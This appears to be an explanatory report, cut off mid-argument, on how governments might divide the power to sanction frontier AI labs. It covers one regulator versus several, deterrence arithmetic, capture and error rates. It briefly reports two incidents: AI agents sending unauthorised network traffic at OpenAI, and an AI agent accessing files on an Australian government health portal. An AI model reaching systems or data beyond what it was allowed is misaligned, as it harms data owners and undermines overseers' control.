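# Allocating Sanctioning Power over Frontier AI Developers: One Oversight Body or Several

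## What sanctioning power is and the ways it can be divided

Frontier AI developers, often called "labs", are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Governments have started to write safety rules for these companies. California's took effect in January 2026, and the European Union began to enforce its own that August. A government that writes such rules must also decide who may punish a lab that breaks them, and whether to give that power to one body or several.

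A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes on a lab for breaking a rule. It may be a fine, an order to stop, the loss of a licence or exclusion from a group. An enforcer is any body that can impose one, such as a government agency, an industry organisation or a rival company. Sanctioning power is concentrated when a single enforcer holds it and dispersed when several do.

### Who could punish a skipped test

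Suppose a lab has publicly promised to test whether each new model could help someone build a biological weapon. It then falls behind a competitor and releases a new one without running the tests.

A central regulator might act first. In the EU that would be the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate a model, restrict its market access and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

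In California, the state attorney general could sue. State law sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to publish a required document or makes a materially false statement about its compliance (The National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The lab's liability would therefore depend largely on what it had written about the missing tests. A court would have to agree before the lab paid anything, and private citizens cannot sue over noncompliance.

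An industry board, run or funded by the labs themselves, could expel the offender. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a precedent in banking. When the United States had no central bank, New York's clearing house inspected any member that was the subject of rumours, and suspended or expelled banks that failed. A rival lab could stop sharing research or security warnings with the offender, and another country could impose its own sanctions. On 10 November 2026, Australian officials announced a plan for a regulator that could penalise frontier AI companies that want to operate there, after an AI agent got into files on a government health portal (EconoTimes, *Australia Proposes AI Regulator With Penalty Powers After OpenAI Portal Access*, 2026).

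### Punishing is a separate job from making rules, inspecting and judging

Sanctioning a lab involves writing a rule, finding out what the lab did, deciding whether it broke the rule, and imposing a penalty. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal, treated standards, visibility into the labs and compliance as separate building blocks. A legislature can give each job to a different body. In California, for example, the legislature wrote the rule, the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, the attorney general brings the case and a court judges it.

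Worldwide, it is more common for a body to inspect AI developers without being able to punish them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies nine dedicated AI regulators, five of which have no enforcement powers, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. The Office also starts with inspection. It first used its new powers in late August 2026 to send labs binding requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes as a tool used before formal proceedings.

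Inspection and punishment depend on each other. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the threat of punishment gives inspectors their leverage when they negotiate with a company, and that without it they risk seeing a disaster coming but being unable to prevent it.

### What each sanction costs, and whom

Sanctions differ in how much they hurt the lab, how much staff and evidence the enforcer needs, and how much litigation and political trouble it faces. The ranking below is rough, and the wording of a particular statute could change it.

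| Sanction | Cost to the enforcer | Harm to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld cooperation | Little procedure, but the rival gives up whatever it was getting in return | Small, unless many rivals join in |
| Expulsion from an industry board | A vote; the board also loses a member, its dues and its view inside the company | Mostly reputation, unless customers, insurers or governments insist on membership |
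| Fine | An investigation and often a lawsuit, partly offset by the money | Depends on its size next to the lab's revenue |
| Order to suspend a model | Strong evidence at short notice, and users lose a service they rely on | Lost sales, and lost ground to competitors while the order lasts |
| Loss of licence or market access | Long proceedings, heavy political resistance, a whole country without the product | Possibly the end of the business in that market |

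Bank supervisors rank such measures by severity, from a letter up to the withdrawal of a licence, and use the milder ones far more often than the most severe. Rosenbacke and colleagues use Credit Suisse to show how this can go wrong. The Swiss supervisor FINMA had broad powers over the bank, used many of them and voiced concerns for years, but it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A severe sanction that everyone expects the enforcer to avoid may deter a company less than a modest one that it expects to face.

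### Four ways to divide the power

Sanctioning power can be divided **by subject**, with each enforcer handling one kind of problem. Britain has separate regulators for competition, finance, communications and data protection, which meet in a joint forum (Wright, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). The EU also divides power partly by subject. The AI Office handles general-purpose models, national authorities handle most other AI systems inside their borders, and a data protection supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

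Sanctioning power can be divided **by territory**, with each country or state punishing what happens within its borders. A lab may then move its work somewhere with weaker rules, a risk that *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) lists among the dangers of its own proposal. Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues that domestic law can also change what companies do abroad, because foreign developers adjust to it and foreign governments copy it.

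When sanctioning power is divided **in parallel**, several enforcers have authority over the same violation and any one of them can act alone. This any-one rule also applies to rocket launches, where a "no-go" from a single station holds the rocket.

When sanctioning power is divided **in series**, every enforcer must consent before a sanction is imposed. California's arrangement works this way on a small scale, since the attorney general must start the case and needs a court to collect a penalty.

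Real systems mix these arrangements. Dividing power by subject or territory spreads it among several bodies, but any given violation may still fall under only one of them, so power can look quite concentrated to the lab. A lab that releases a model worldwide, however, may break the rules of many countries at once, and division by territory then works much like an any-one rule.

### When a threat of punishment deters

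The economics of enforcement goes back to Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, who treated the probability of punishment, its size and its form as things that a society chooses, partly through what it spends on police and courts. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, put the core of it in one line of arithmetic. A fine of $1,000 with a one-in-ten chance of conviction is, to a first approximation, an expected punishment of $100. The threat deters a violation when

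*p* × *F* > *g*

where *p* is the probability that an enforcer catches and punishes the violator, *F* is the penalty and *g* is what the violator gains.

A lab with a yearly turnover of €20 billion might gain €100 million by skipping its tests and releasing a model a month early. The EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover would limit the fine to €600 million. If the lab thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of paying that maximum, the expected penalty is €60 million, which is less than the gain. The chance would have to exceed one in six to make the violation unprofitable. A single $1 million penalty, as in California, could not offset the gain even if punishment were certain, though penalties for separate violations add up.

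The gain is hard to estimate because it includes a lead over competitors as well as sales, and a lab that fears losing its place at the frontier may value that lead very highly.

Raising *p* takes staff and money, so if an enforcer can pursue only a few cases a year, *p* is low for most violators. Raising *F* seems to require neither, but Stigler argued that penalties for lesser offences must be low enough that worse offences can be punished more severely. If a thief loses his hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take five thousand. Similarly, a lab that would lose its licence for a late report would face no further penalty for skipping the tests as well. Enforcers also make mistakes, and a severe penalty does more harm when it falls on an innocent company.

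The division of power affects the condition mainly through *p*. Suppose two enforcers would each independently punish a given violation half the time. Under the any-one rule, the lab escapes only if both let it go, so *p* is 75%. Under the all-must-agree rule, both must choose to punish, so *p* is 25%. If the case is assigned to one of them by subject or territory, *p* stays at 50%. Two agencies that read the same leaked documents are hardly independent, and the more correlated their decisions are, the closer the first two figures come to 50%.

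### Capture

All of this assumes that the enforcer wants to enforce. An enforcer is captured when it comes to serve the companies it oversees, or some other private or political interest, instead of its mandate. The favoured firm then faces a *p* close to zero, and the enforcer may penalise the firm's competitors.

Stigler is also the economist most associated with this idea. In an earlier essay he claimed that industries in effect acquire regulation and shape it to keep out new entrants, which a speaker in Chicago Booth's *Who Will Regulate the Regulators* calls "a bit extreme". The suspicion is much older. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new federal railroad commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though the supervision was almost entirely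 nominal, and that it would grow friendlier to the railroads with age.

Scholars have quoted that letter for decades as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that the letter proves only that one man with a stake in the matter predicted capture. They accept that capture is real and think good design can limit it, but they say observers diagnose it far too easily, often from a revolving door and a bad outcome. Their own stricter definition, which Carleton University's *Regulatory Capture* reproduces, requires that regulation repeatedly serve the industry over the public and that the industry's own intent or action be the cause. A wider definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), includes any special interest that sways any form of state intervention. The wider definition fits AI better because, besides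 the labs, a regulator could face pressure from teachers, doctors and lawyers whose work AI might replace, and from the government of the day.

### Why frontier AI is an unusual industry to police

Only five to ten companies in the United States develop frontier AI, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, and each spends hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce its systems. A modest team of inspectors could in principle monitor all of them, which no food or factory inspectorate can do in its own industry. But each company is rich enough to hire the inspectors away or outlast them in court. The Information, a technology news outlet, estimates that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, considers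 the pay gap a particular danger because officials who could earn far more at a lab may become too deferential to it.

The labs hold the evidence, and even they may be slow to understand it. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from the company's AI agents, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An outside enforcer would have begun investigating later and with less information.

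Rules also become outdated quickly. California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that in the same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below that threshold. The Californian law now in force uses the same number. An enforcer whose powers depend on such a threshold can lose authority over important cases even if the law stays the same. *Law Proofing the Future* says that fast innovation, hidden information and concentrated resources also make capture more likely.

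The last peculiarity is that a fine may not undo any of the harm. Once a lab has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can keep a copy, so an order to suspend the model comes too late. A fine can still deter a lab that knows it is breaking a rule, but it does much less to deter one that has sincerely misjudged the danger. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, however great the damage. For such harms, the power to hold back a release matters more than the size of the penalty.

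### The main positions

Some authors want a strong public supervisor. Wills would let labs train the largest models only if they submit to officials who can delay releases, order changes and, in extreme cases, revoke licences. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, concedes that such officials sometimes have little accountability, and defends supervision only where no other approach is adequate.

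A British variant would separate inspecting labs from punishing them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests that the best option might be an independent regulator with enforcement powers, with the AI Security Institute kept separate as a source of expertise. Labs might cooperate less freely with scientists who could also penalise them.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a centralised government regulator and proposes private governance instead. It predicts that the labs would try to capture a central regulator, as would schools, hospitals, law firms and other groups whose income AI threatens.

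Supporters of regulatory markets want governments to license private regulators and require every lab to buy oversight from one. These regulators would compete for customers and could collect fines or impose requirements (*Regulatory Markets*, 2023). *Both eyes open* (2023) adds that even a powerful company would find it hard to collude with most regulators in a large, overlapping set.

Rosenbacke and colleagues favour what governance scholars call a polycentric arrangement, in which several partly independent centres each hold some power and monitor one another. Labs would first publish who inside the company can stop a release, then a contract would give an outsider that power, and finally a law would follow.

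*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes pairing national regulators with international bodies modelled on those for nuclear energy and weapons. Access to the newest AI chips could depend on accepting oversight, so the sanction for refusing would be exclusion from the chip supply.

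## How limited and unlimited sanctions change what developers do

All of these proposals rely on a threat, and its force depends on how often the enforcer could carry it out. Sanction capacity is the number of violators an enforcer can punish in a given period with its staff, money and legal powers. Sanctions are limited when that number is smaller than the number of companies that might break the rule. An agency that oversees five labs with one litigation team has limited sanctions, even if the law lets it fine all five.

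When sanctions are limited, one cannot check the deterrence condition given earlier, *p* × *F* > *g*, separately for each lab, because a lab's chance of punishment, *p*, falls as more of the others break the rule.

### Five labs and one case a year

The rest of this section uses an example with invented numbers. Five labs, A to E, have each promised to run the same safety tests. Each would gain $380 million a year by skipping them, and the penalty for skipping them is $1 billion. The enforcer sees every violation but can bring only one case a year. If several labs violate, it picks one at random. The labs care only about money and count a one-in-five chance of losing $1 billion as a loss of $200 million.

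If all five skip the tests, each gains $380 million and expects to lose $200 million. Any lab would lose money if it alone started running the tests, so all five keep skipping them.

When the other four labs run the tests, Lab A does better by running them too. If A alone skipped them, the enforcer would bring its one case against A, which would be certain to lose $1 billion. The same is true of each of the other labs, so all five comply.

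Economists call each of these outcomes an equilibrium, because no lab can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The labs, the law and the enforcer's budget are the same in both. But the enforcer punishes more in the worse outcome, where it collects a fine every year while five labs skip their tests. In the better one, it never has to bring a case.

Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, based an argument about criminal justice on this pattern. Punishment is scarce, costly and painful, so a good strategy uses no more than deterrence requires. They argued that a higher probability of punishment can reduce the total amount of punishment by "tipping" a population from the high-violation equilibrium to the low-violation one.

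In the example, if two labs skip the tests, each expects to lose $500 million and would rather comply. If three skip them, each expects to lose $333 million, so violating is more profitable than complying and the other two labs have reason to do the same. Compliance can therefore survive one or two violations in a year, but three could end it.

A temporary increase in enforcement capacity can have a lasting effect for the same reason. If the enforcer borrowed enough staff to bring two cases in one year, five violators would each expect to lose $400 million and would stop. The borrowed staff could then leave, because one case a year is enough to keep all five labs compliant as long as each expects the others to comply.

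### Announcing who comes first

The enforcer can also remove the bad outcome without extra staff by announcing in advance that, if several labs violate, it will prosecute whichever ranks highest on a published list running from A to E. Lab A would then certainly be punished for violating, whatever the others do, so it complies. Lab B can predict this and knows that it is next in line, so it complies too, and the same reasoning applies to C, D and E. The capacity to prosecute one lab is therefore enough to deter all five, and the enforcer never has to use it.

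*Carrots, Sticks, and the Multiplication Effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2005) gives an extreme example of this logic, in which a dictator controls six billion people with one bullet. Whenever someone obeys, the dictator keeps the bullet and can threaten the next person with it. Rewards can't be reused this way, because the enforcer has to pay everyone who complies. Paying the five labs to run their tests would cost at least $1.9 billion a year.

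The same two economists show that the trick fails if the parties can coordinate and compensate one another. Suppose all five labs agree to skip the tests and let Lab A take the fine. Lab A gains $380 million and pays $1 billion, so it loses $620 million. If each of the other four pays Lab A $160 million, Lab A comes out $20 million ahead and the others keep $220 million each. The penalty would have to exceed the labs' combined gain of $1.9 billion to make such a deal unprofitable. Rivals would find the deal hard to hide, and it would probably be illegal, but it is easier to imagine among five companies than among thousands of taxpayers.

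A lab that will violate whatever the penalty causes a different problem. Suppose Lab E would gain $1.2 billion by skipping its tests, more than the penalty. If E is first on the list, it violates and uses up the year's only case, so the other four can violate safely. If E is last, the other four comply and the enforcer still has its case left for E. The enforcer should therefore put the lab most likely to defy it last, although that would be hard to explain to a legislature.

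The enforcer must also keep its word. If Lab C's violation turns out to be far more dangerous than Lab A's, officials will want to prosecute C, and a lab that foresees this will not trust the list. A rule that names no company may be easier to defend. Operation Ceasefire, an American programme against gang killings, publicly gave priority to homicides in the order they occurred, so no gang wanted to be the first to kill. An AI enforcer could likewise promise to pursue whichever lab broke the rule first that year, provided it could establish when each violation occurred.

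### A trial on taxpayers in Lima

A district of Lima tried a priority order on people with overdue property taxes. In *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) randomly divided 13,432 of them into two groups. The district could send several thousand legal writs a month but could seize money from only about 400 bank accounts, because each seizure (a garnishment) involved lawyers and a bank.

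In one group, the district followed its usual practice of telling everyone at once that they owed money, sending writs to most of them, waiting a quarter and then pursuing mainly the largest debts. In the other group, it ranked taxpayers by how much it expected to collect for each seizure it might have to make, so people who probably could not pay ranked lower. It told the top 400 that it would seize the money if they did not pay by a deadline, on average six weeks away. It told the next 400 that they had twelve weeks but might move into the top group sooner. It did not promise seizure to the rest. Each week, others took the places of those who had paid.

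Over five months, the district collected 9.2% more from the ranked group, or an estimated 7.5% more after correcting for a few large payments. It made almost the same number of seizures in both groups, 533 and 531. It also sent the ranked group far fewer notices and writs, which saved staff time.

The gain is modest next to the complete compliance in the five-lab example. One reason is that people took time to pay. In theory, everyone at the top of the list settles immediately, which frees the enforcer to threaten someone else. In Lima, slow payment delayed this, and Kapon and colleagues conclude that it can be better to threaten more people than the enforcer could punish. A lab that needs months to set up a test would cause the same delay. A low place on the list also did little to increase repayment. The twelve-week promise raised it slightly, and people in the lowest group became slightly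 less likely to pay.

Writs worked about as well as a place at the top of the list, even though the district enforced them only weakly. Many residents apparently overestimated the risk of enforcement. Five labs with legal departments would probably estimate it better, so an enforcer could not rely as much on bluffing. The labs could also fight a penalty in court for much longer than a resident with a modest tax bill.

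### When inspections are the bottleneck

The priority order works because a threat of punishment uses no capacity while everyone complies. But inspections take time even when inspectors find nothing wrong.

Suppose the enforcer could punish every violator it found but could inspect only one lab a year. If it chose at random, each of the five labs would face an expected loss of $200 million for violating, based on a one-in-five chance of discovery, whatever the other labs did. All five would violate. If the enforcer instead announced that it would toss a coin to decide between inspecting A and B, the expected loss for each of those two would rise to $500 million, and both would comply. Labs C, D and E would know they would not be inspected and would keep violating. The enforcer could not switch its inspections to C once A and B complied, because both would start skipping tests when the inspections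 stopped.

*The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (Lando and Shavell, 2002) shows when this kind of concentration makes sense. In its example, a false tax claim gains the taxpayer $100 and carries a $1,000 penalty. Auditing 6% of all taxpayers produces an expected penalty of $60, which deters nobody. Auditing 12% of those whose names begin with A to M, and nobody else, raises that group's expected penalty to $120 and deters all of them, while the other half continue to cheat.

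Their general result is that each police officer or auditor does the most good at a particular level of enforcement. If the budget is too small to reach that level everywhere, the enforcer should reach it in one part of the population and ignore the rest. This works only if the enforcer announces where it is concentrating and people there cannot easily move into the unwatched group. A lab that could avoid inspection by moving its training abroad would defeat the policy.

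Lando and Shavell add up the harm from each violation, so halving the number of violators halves the harm. This assumption fits speeding and tax fraud better than frontier AI. If a single untested model could cause a catastrophe, leaving three of five labs unwatched is a poor result even when it is the best the budget allows. They also find that concentrating enforcement has no advantage if the state can hire more enforcers at a constant cost each, because any level of enforcement worth paying for in one place is then worth paying for everywhere.

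### Adding a second enforcer

In the earlier example, an enforcer sees every violation but can bring only one case a year, and there is no published list. Now a second enforcer with the same powers gains authority over the same labs, and the law bars the two from fining a lab twice for the same violation.

If the two enforcers coordinate, they prosecute two different labs. When all five labs violate, each then has a two-in-five chance of punishment and expects to lose $400 million. That is more than the $380 million gain, so the bad outcome in which all five violate disappears. If each enforcer instead picks a lab at random and independently, they choose the same one a fifth of the time and waste a case. Each violator then has a 64% chance (4/5 × 4/5) of escaping both enforcers. Its expected loss is $360 million, which is less than its gain, so it keeps violating.

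The table gives the expected loss, in millions of dollars, for a lab that violates. Violation pays wherever the figure is below 380.

| Labs violating | One enforcer | Two, coordinated | Two, picking independently | Enough capacity for every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 333 | 667 | 556 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 250 | 500 | 438 | 1,000 |
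| 5 | 200 | 400 | 360 | 1,000 |

The difference between $400 million and $360 million matters here only because the gain lies between them. Either arrangement would end general violation if the gain were $300 million, and neither would if it were $450 million. Even without coordination, the second enforcer makes general violation less stable. If one of the five labs reforms, the remaining four each expect to lose $438 million and have reason to reform too.

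Coordination also saves work before any case reaches court. Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, points out that a single enforcer avoids duplicate investigations and can process information on a larger scale than competing enforcers can. However, two enforcers may make different mistakes or serve different interests, which the next section discusses.

### When the limit disappears

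Now suppose the enforcer can bring as many cases as there are violators. Skipping the tests costs a lab $1 billion whether one lab does it or five, so running the tests is each lab's best choice whatever the others do. The bad outcome no longer occurs, even without a published list. A second enforcer adds no deterrence, since punishment is already certain.

An enforcer can get this effect with much less than unlimited capacity. If it can bring *K* cases a year against *N* labs, violation by all of them stops being profitable when the expected penalty per lab, *K* × *F* / *N*, exceeds the gain, *g*. With five labs, a $1 billion penalty and a $380 million gain, *K* has to exceed 1.9, so two cases a year are enough. But extra capacity cannot make up for a penalty smaller than the gain. If each lab gained $1.2 billion from skipping its tests, all five would skip them and pay the $1 billion penalty.

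An enforcer with ample capacity can threaten every lab without using any of that capacity, as long as the threats work and it does not have to carry them out. It therefore has less reason to hold back than an agency that can bring only one case a year and has to choose it carefully. It can pursue trivial violations or use the threat of sanctions to get something else.

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest illustrate the danger with a criminal who threatens to destroy a $100 painting unless the owner pays $90. The owner pays, the criminal returns the next day with the same demand, and the owner ends up paying $180 to protect something worth $100. An official could similarly threaten a lab with suspension unless it dropped a public criticism of the government, then return with another demand. In a later article, *Carrots versus sticks*, De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2009) call punishments "inherently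 more dangerous tools" than rewards when the enforcer is not motivated by the public interest. They also argue that punishments lose some of their advantages when the enforcer is poorly informed, as an AI regulator often will be.

Removing the limit on sanctions also makes mistakes more expensive, because the limit protected compliant labs as well as violators. Suppose the enforcer wrongly concludes 5% of the time that a compliant lab has broken the rule. If it reviews and can punish every lab, each compliant lab expects to lose $50 million a year to error. If it can review only one lab in five, the expected loss is $10 million.

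A lab can respond to that risk by avoiding lawful activities that an enforcer might mistake for violations. Economists call this over-deterrence. Dari-Mattiacci gives the example of someone who stops eating in restaurants for fear of picking up the wrong umbrella and being convicted of theft. Similarly, a lab might shelve a useful medical model because the model's biological knowledge could make an enforcer suspect the company.

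Penalties that legislators set when enforcement was weak can also over-deter labs once enforcement improves. Friedman (1981) quotes a rule from the legal scholar Richard Posner, under which the best penalty is the social cost of the act divided by the probability of imposing the penalty. If skipping the tests causes $500 million of harm on average and violators have a one-in-five chance of punishment, the penalty should be $2.5 billion. If the legislature later gives the enforcer enough staff to punish every violator, it should cut the penalty to $500 million. Otherwise, labs would face a penalty five times the average harm they caused.

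This objection is weak for the worst risks. When the harm reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, the penalty under Posner's rule is more than any lab could pay, so the danger is that the actual penalty will be too low. Over-deterrence is more likely for lesser breaches, such as late reports and badly drafted documents. Shavell reaches a similar conclusion for enforcers who can discover many kinds of offence at once, as an inspector inside a lab could. In his model, the best sanctions are low for minor harms, rise with the harm, and become extreme only for the worst acts.

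### Fines that pay for the enforcer

Letting enforcers keep the fines they collect seems a natural way to pay for enforcement. For centuries, the English Crown shared fines with the private individuals who brought offenders to court. In 1974 Becker and Stigler proposed a modern version in which anyone could prosecute a violator and keep the whole fine, but would have to pay the defendant's legal costs if the case failed.

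Landes and Posner replied in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1974) that enforcers paid in this way would pursue too many offenders. Suppose a legislature sets a high fine so that the state can deter offences while catching only a few offenders, which saves money on enforcement. Private enforcers would earn more from each offender they caught, so they would look for more of them. A public agency that did not depend on the fines could catch only a few and accept the saving.

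Polinsky found that when the harm is large, private enforcers tend to enforce too little rather than too much. They stay in business only if fines cover their costs. A serious danger justifies so much enforcement that nearly everyone complies, leaving few fines to collect, so private enforcers would stop short of that level. If the harm is large enough and fines could deter violators, public enforcement does better even when it costs much more to run.

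Frontier AI seems closer to Polinsky's case, at least for rules meant to prevent catastrophes. In the five-lab example, an enforcer that kept its fines would collect $1 billion a year while all five labs skipped their tests. If it published a priority list that worked, its income would fall to zero. A public agency whose budget depended on fines would face the same temptation to let violations continue, and so would licensed private regulators if they could collect fines, as some authors propose. Polinsky's remedy is to pay private enforcers something other than the fine for each violator they catch. This can work well when enforcers compete, but generally not when one company has a monopoly on enforcement.

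### Penalties too large to collect or to believe

An enforcer short of staff can also try raising the penalty. If it brings one case a year and five labs are violating the rules, a penalty above $1.9 billion would make each lab expect to lose more than $380 million. Becker showed that a fine costs society almost nothing because it only moves money from one party to another. If offenders care only about the average result, the cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on those few.

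Raising a fine beyond what the violator owns adds no deterrence, as Landes and Posner note. If a lab with $1.5 billion has a one-in-five chance of being fined everything it has, it expects to lose $300 million, so at those odds no fine would stop it from skipping the tests to gain $380 million. A credible priority list would stop it by making the fine certain, because a certain fine only has to exceed the gain.

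Large penalties may also make the enforcer or the court reluctant to impose them. Becker himself acknowledged that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high, and he noted that England in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries seldom executed people for less serious crimes, although the law allowed it. If a court would uphold a $1 billion fine 90% of the time but a $3 billion fine only 25% of the time, a lab certain to be prosecuted would expect to lose $900 million under the smaller fine and $750 million under the larger one.

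### Suspension orders and contested fines

In practice, an agency's capacity depends on the sanction as well as on the agency's size. The difference between ordering an AI company to stop and making it pay is probably similar to the gap in Lima between writs and seizures.

A contested fine is a limited sanction, because an oversight body's lawyers cannot start another case while they spend years defending the fine on appeal. The body is then in the same position as the enforcer that can bring only one case a year.

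A suspension order is much closer to an unlimited sanction than a fine is. The enforcer has no money to collect, and if five labs have skipped the same test, it could send all five nearly the same order in a week. It still needs legal authority and enough evidence to act, and a lab can still force a long case by challenging the order in court. If the order stays in force while the court decides, delay hurts the lab, whereas delay in a dispute over an unpaid fine usually helps it.

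Becker pointed out that most punishments other than fines hurt other people as well as the offender, and this is true of suspensions. Suspending five labs at once might take the enforcer little more effort than suspending one, but it could deprive a country of most of its advanced AI services. Labs that break the rules together may therefore expect the enforcer to back down, even though it could stop them all.

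## Why dividing the power can help or harm

In the five-lab example, a second enforcer mattered only because it could bring another case. Real enforcers also make different mistakes, face different pressures, and behave differently when they know another enforcer could act instead. Economists and political scientists have mostly modelled these effects one at a time. The calculations below illustrate their models with invented numbers and assume that every enforcer has enough staff to pursue any case it wants.

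### Mistakes

An honest and competent enforcer will still miss some violations and punish some innocent labs. Economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) that an organisation's structure affects how its members' errors combine. They compared a hierarchy, in which a project needs every reviewer's approval, with a "polyarchy", in which one approval is enough.

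The same arithmetic applies to sanctions. Suppose three agencies judge whether a lab ran its required tests. Each agency, working independently, punishes 70% of the labs that skipped the tests and 10% of the labs that ran them.

| Who must decide to punish | Violators punished | Compliant labs punished |
|---|---|---|
| A single enforcer | 70% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 97.3% | 27.1% |
| A majority of three | 78.4% | 2.8% |
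| All three | 34.3% | 0.1% |

Under the any-one rule, a violator escapes only if all three agencies miss it, which happens 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But a compliant lab goes unpunished only if all three judge it correctly, so more than a quarter of compliant labs are punished. The majority rule makes both errors less often than a single enforcer, because at least two agencies have to make the same mistake to change the outcome. It also takes more work than a single enforcer, and Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, list the hours committees take among their drawbacks.

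The best rule depends on how the harm from a missed violation compares with the harm from a wrongful sanction. If 100 of 1,000 model releases are violations, the any-one rule misses about 3 violators and punishes 244 compliant labs, while the majority rule misses 22 and punishes 25. The any-one rule is better only if a missed violation does about twelve times as much harm as a wrongful sanction. Missing the release of an untested model that could help someone build a biological weapon would easily meet that threshold, but missing a late report would not. Requiring all three agencies to agree is better than the majority rule only if a wrongful sanction does nearly twice as much harm as a missed violation.

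Wrongful sanctions also weaken deterrence. A lab that may pay the penalty anyway has less reason to comply, so the deterrence condition becomes

(*p* − *q*) × *F* > *g*

where *q* is the chance that an enforcer punishes a lab that followed the rule. The gap between *p* and *q* is 60 percentage points with a single enforcer, 70 under the any-one rule and 76 under the majority rule. The any-one rule catches the most violators, but the majority rule gives labs the strongest reason to behave.

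In *Multiregulation and Development*, a survey of arguments for having one regulator or several, Laffont (2000) concludes from the Sah and Stiglitz model that hierarchies suit decisions where mistakes are very harmful and bad projects are common, such as those in public health and security. Laffont counts a hierarchy as a form of centralisation, which can mislead a reader who is thinking about sanctions. If three agencies must all approve a model before its release, any one of them can block it, so his argument for hierarchical approval supports an any-one rule when the sanction is to stop a release. He suggests that American merger control may have a similar rationale, since the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private parties can all contest a merger.

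These gains depend on the agencies making different mistakes. If all three rely on the same outside evaluator's report, they will punish the same labs, and every row of the table becomes 70% of violators and 10% of compliant labs. If they rely on a shared report in half of all cases, the any-one rule punishes about 84% of violators and 19% of compliant labs. Frontier AI enforcers are likely to share mistakes, because the labs hold most of the evidence and few outsiders can evaluate it.

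Poor judgment also makes the any-one rule more dangerous. If each agency wrongly punished 20% of compliant labs, the any-one rule would punish almost half of them. Putting the best people in a single agency might avoid this, and Laffont accepts that careful selection favours centralisation. But he adds that a country with a single decision-maker will have more volatile results, and that a varied group may react better to unexpected events.

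### Capture

Now suppose the labs have a 30% chance of capturing each of the three enforcers, and a captured enforcer never punishes them. Under the any-one rule, enforcement fails completely only if the labs capture all three, which has a 2.7% chance of happening. If all three must agree, one captured enforcer can block a sanction, and the chance that the labs capture at least one is 65.7%.

The ranking reverses if the danger is a government that wants to punish a lab for criticising it. Suppose the government has a 30% chance of gaining control of each enforcer. Under the any-one rule, it needs to control only one of them to punish the lab.

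| Who must decide to punish | Labs can block every sanction | Government can punish a critic |
|---|---|---|
| A single enforcer | 30% | 30% |
| Any one of three | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| A majority of three | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| All three | 65.7% | 2.7% |

A legislature that worries equally about both dangers might prefer the majority rule, which offers modest protection against each. But the rule loses its advantage when capture and ordinary mistakes occur together. An enforcer that is honest 70% of the time, and catches 70% of violators when it is honest, punishes 49% of violators. Three such enforcers deciding by majority punish 48.5%, slightly less than one alone, because a majority vote amplifies whatever its members do more often than not, and each of these fails to punish 51% of the time. Under the any-one rule, the three still punish 86.7%.

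These figures assume that each enforcer is captured independently. If one lobby either captures all three enforcers or captures none, the failure rate is 30% under every rule and the extra enforcers add no protection. The labs have many interests in common and could easily run a single campaign. Three agencies that depend on the same budget committee and hire from the same companies could all give in to that campaign.

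In the best-known formal model of this subject, *Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Laffont and the economist David Martimort found that competition between regulators can make collusion with a firm easier to prevent. Unlike the previous argument, theirs doesn't rely on luck. In a simple version in Laffont's survey, a firm offers to pay a regulator to hide evidence, and the government must offer the regulator at least as much to report it.

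Suppose a lab would pay $100 million to keep a problem hidden. There are two ways to investigate, and each finds the problem 70% of the time. A single regulator who uses both finds it 91% of the time. The government has to promise that regulator $100 million for reporting it, at an expected cost of $91 million.

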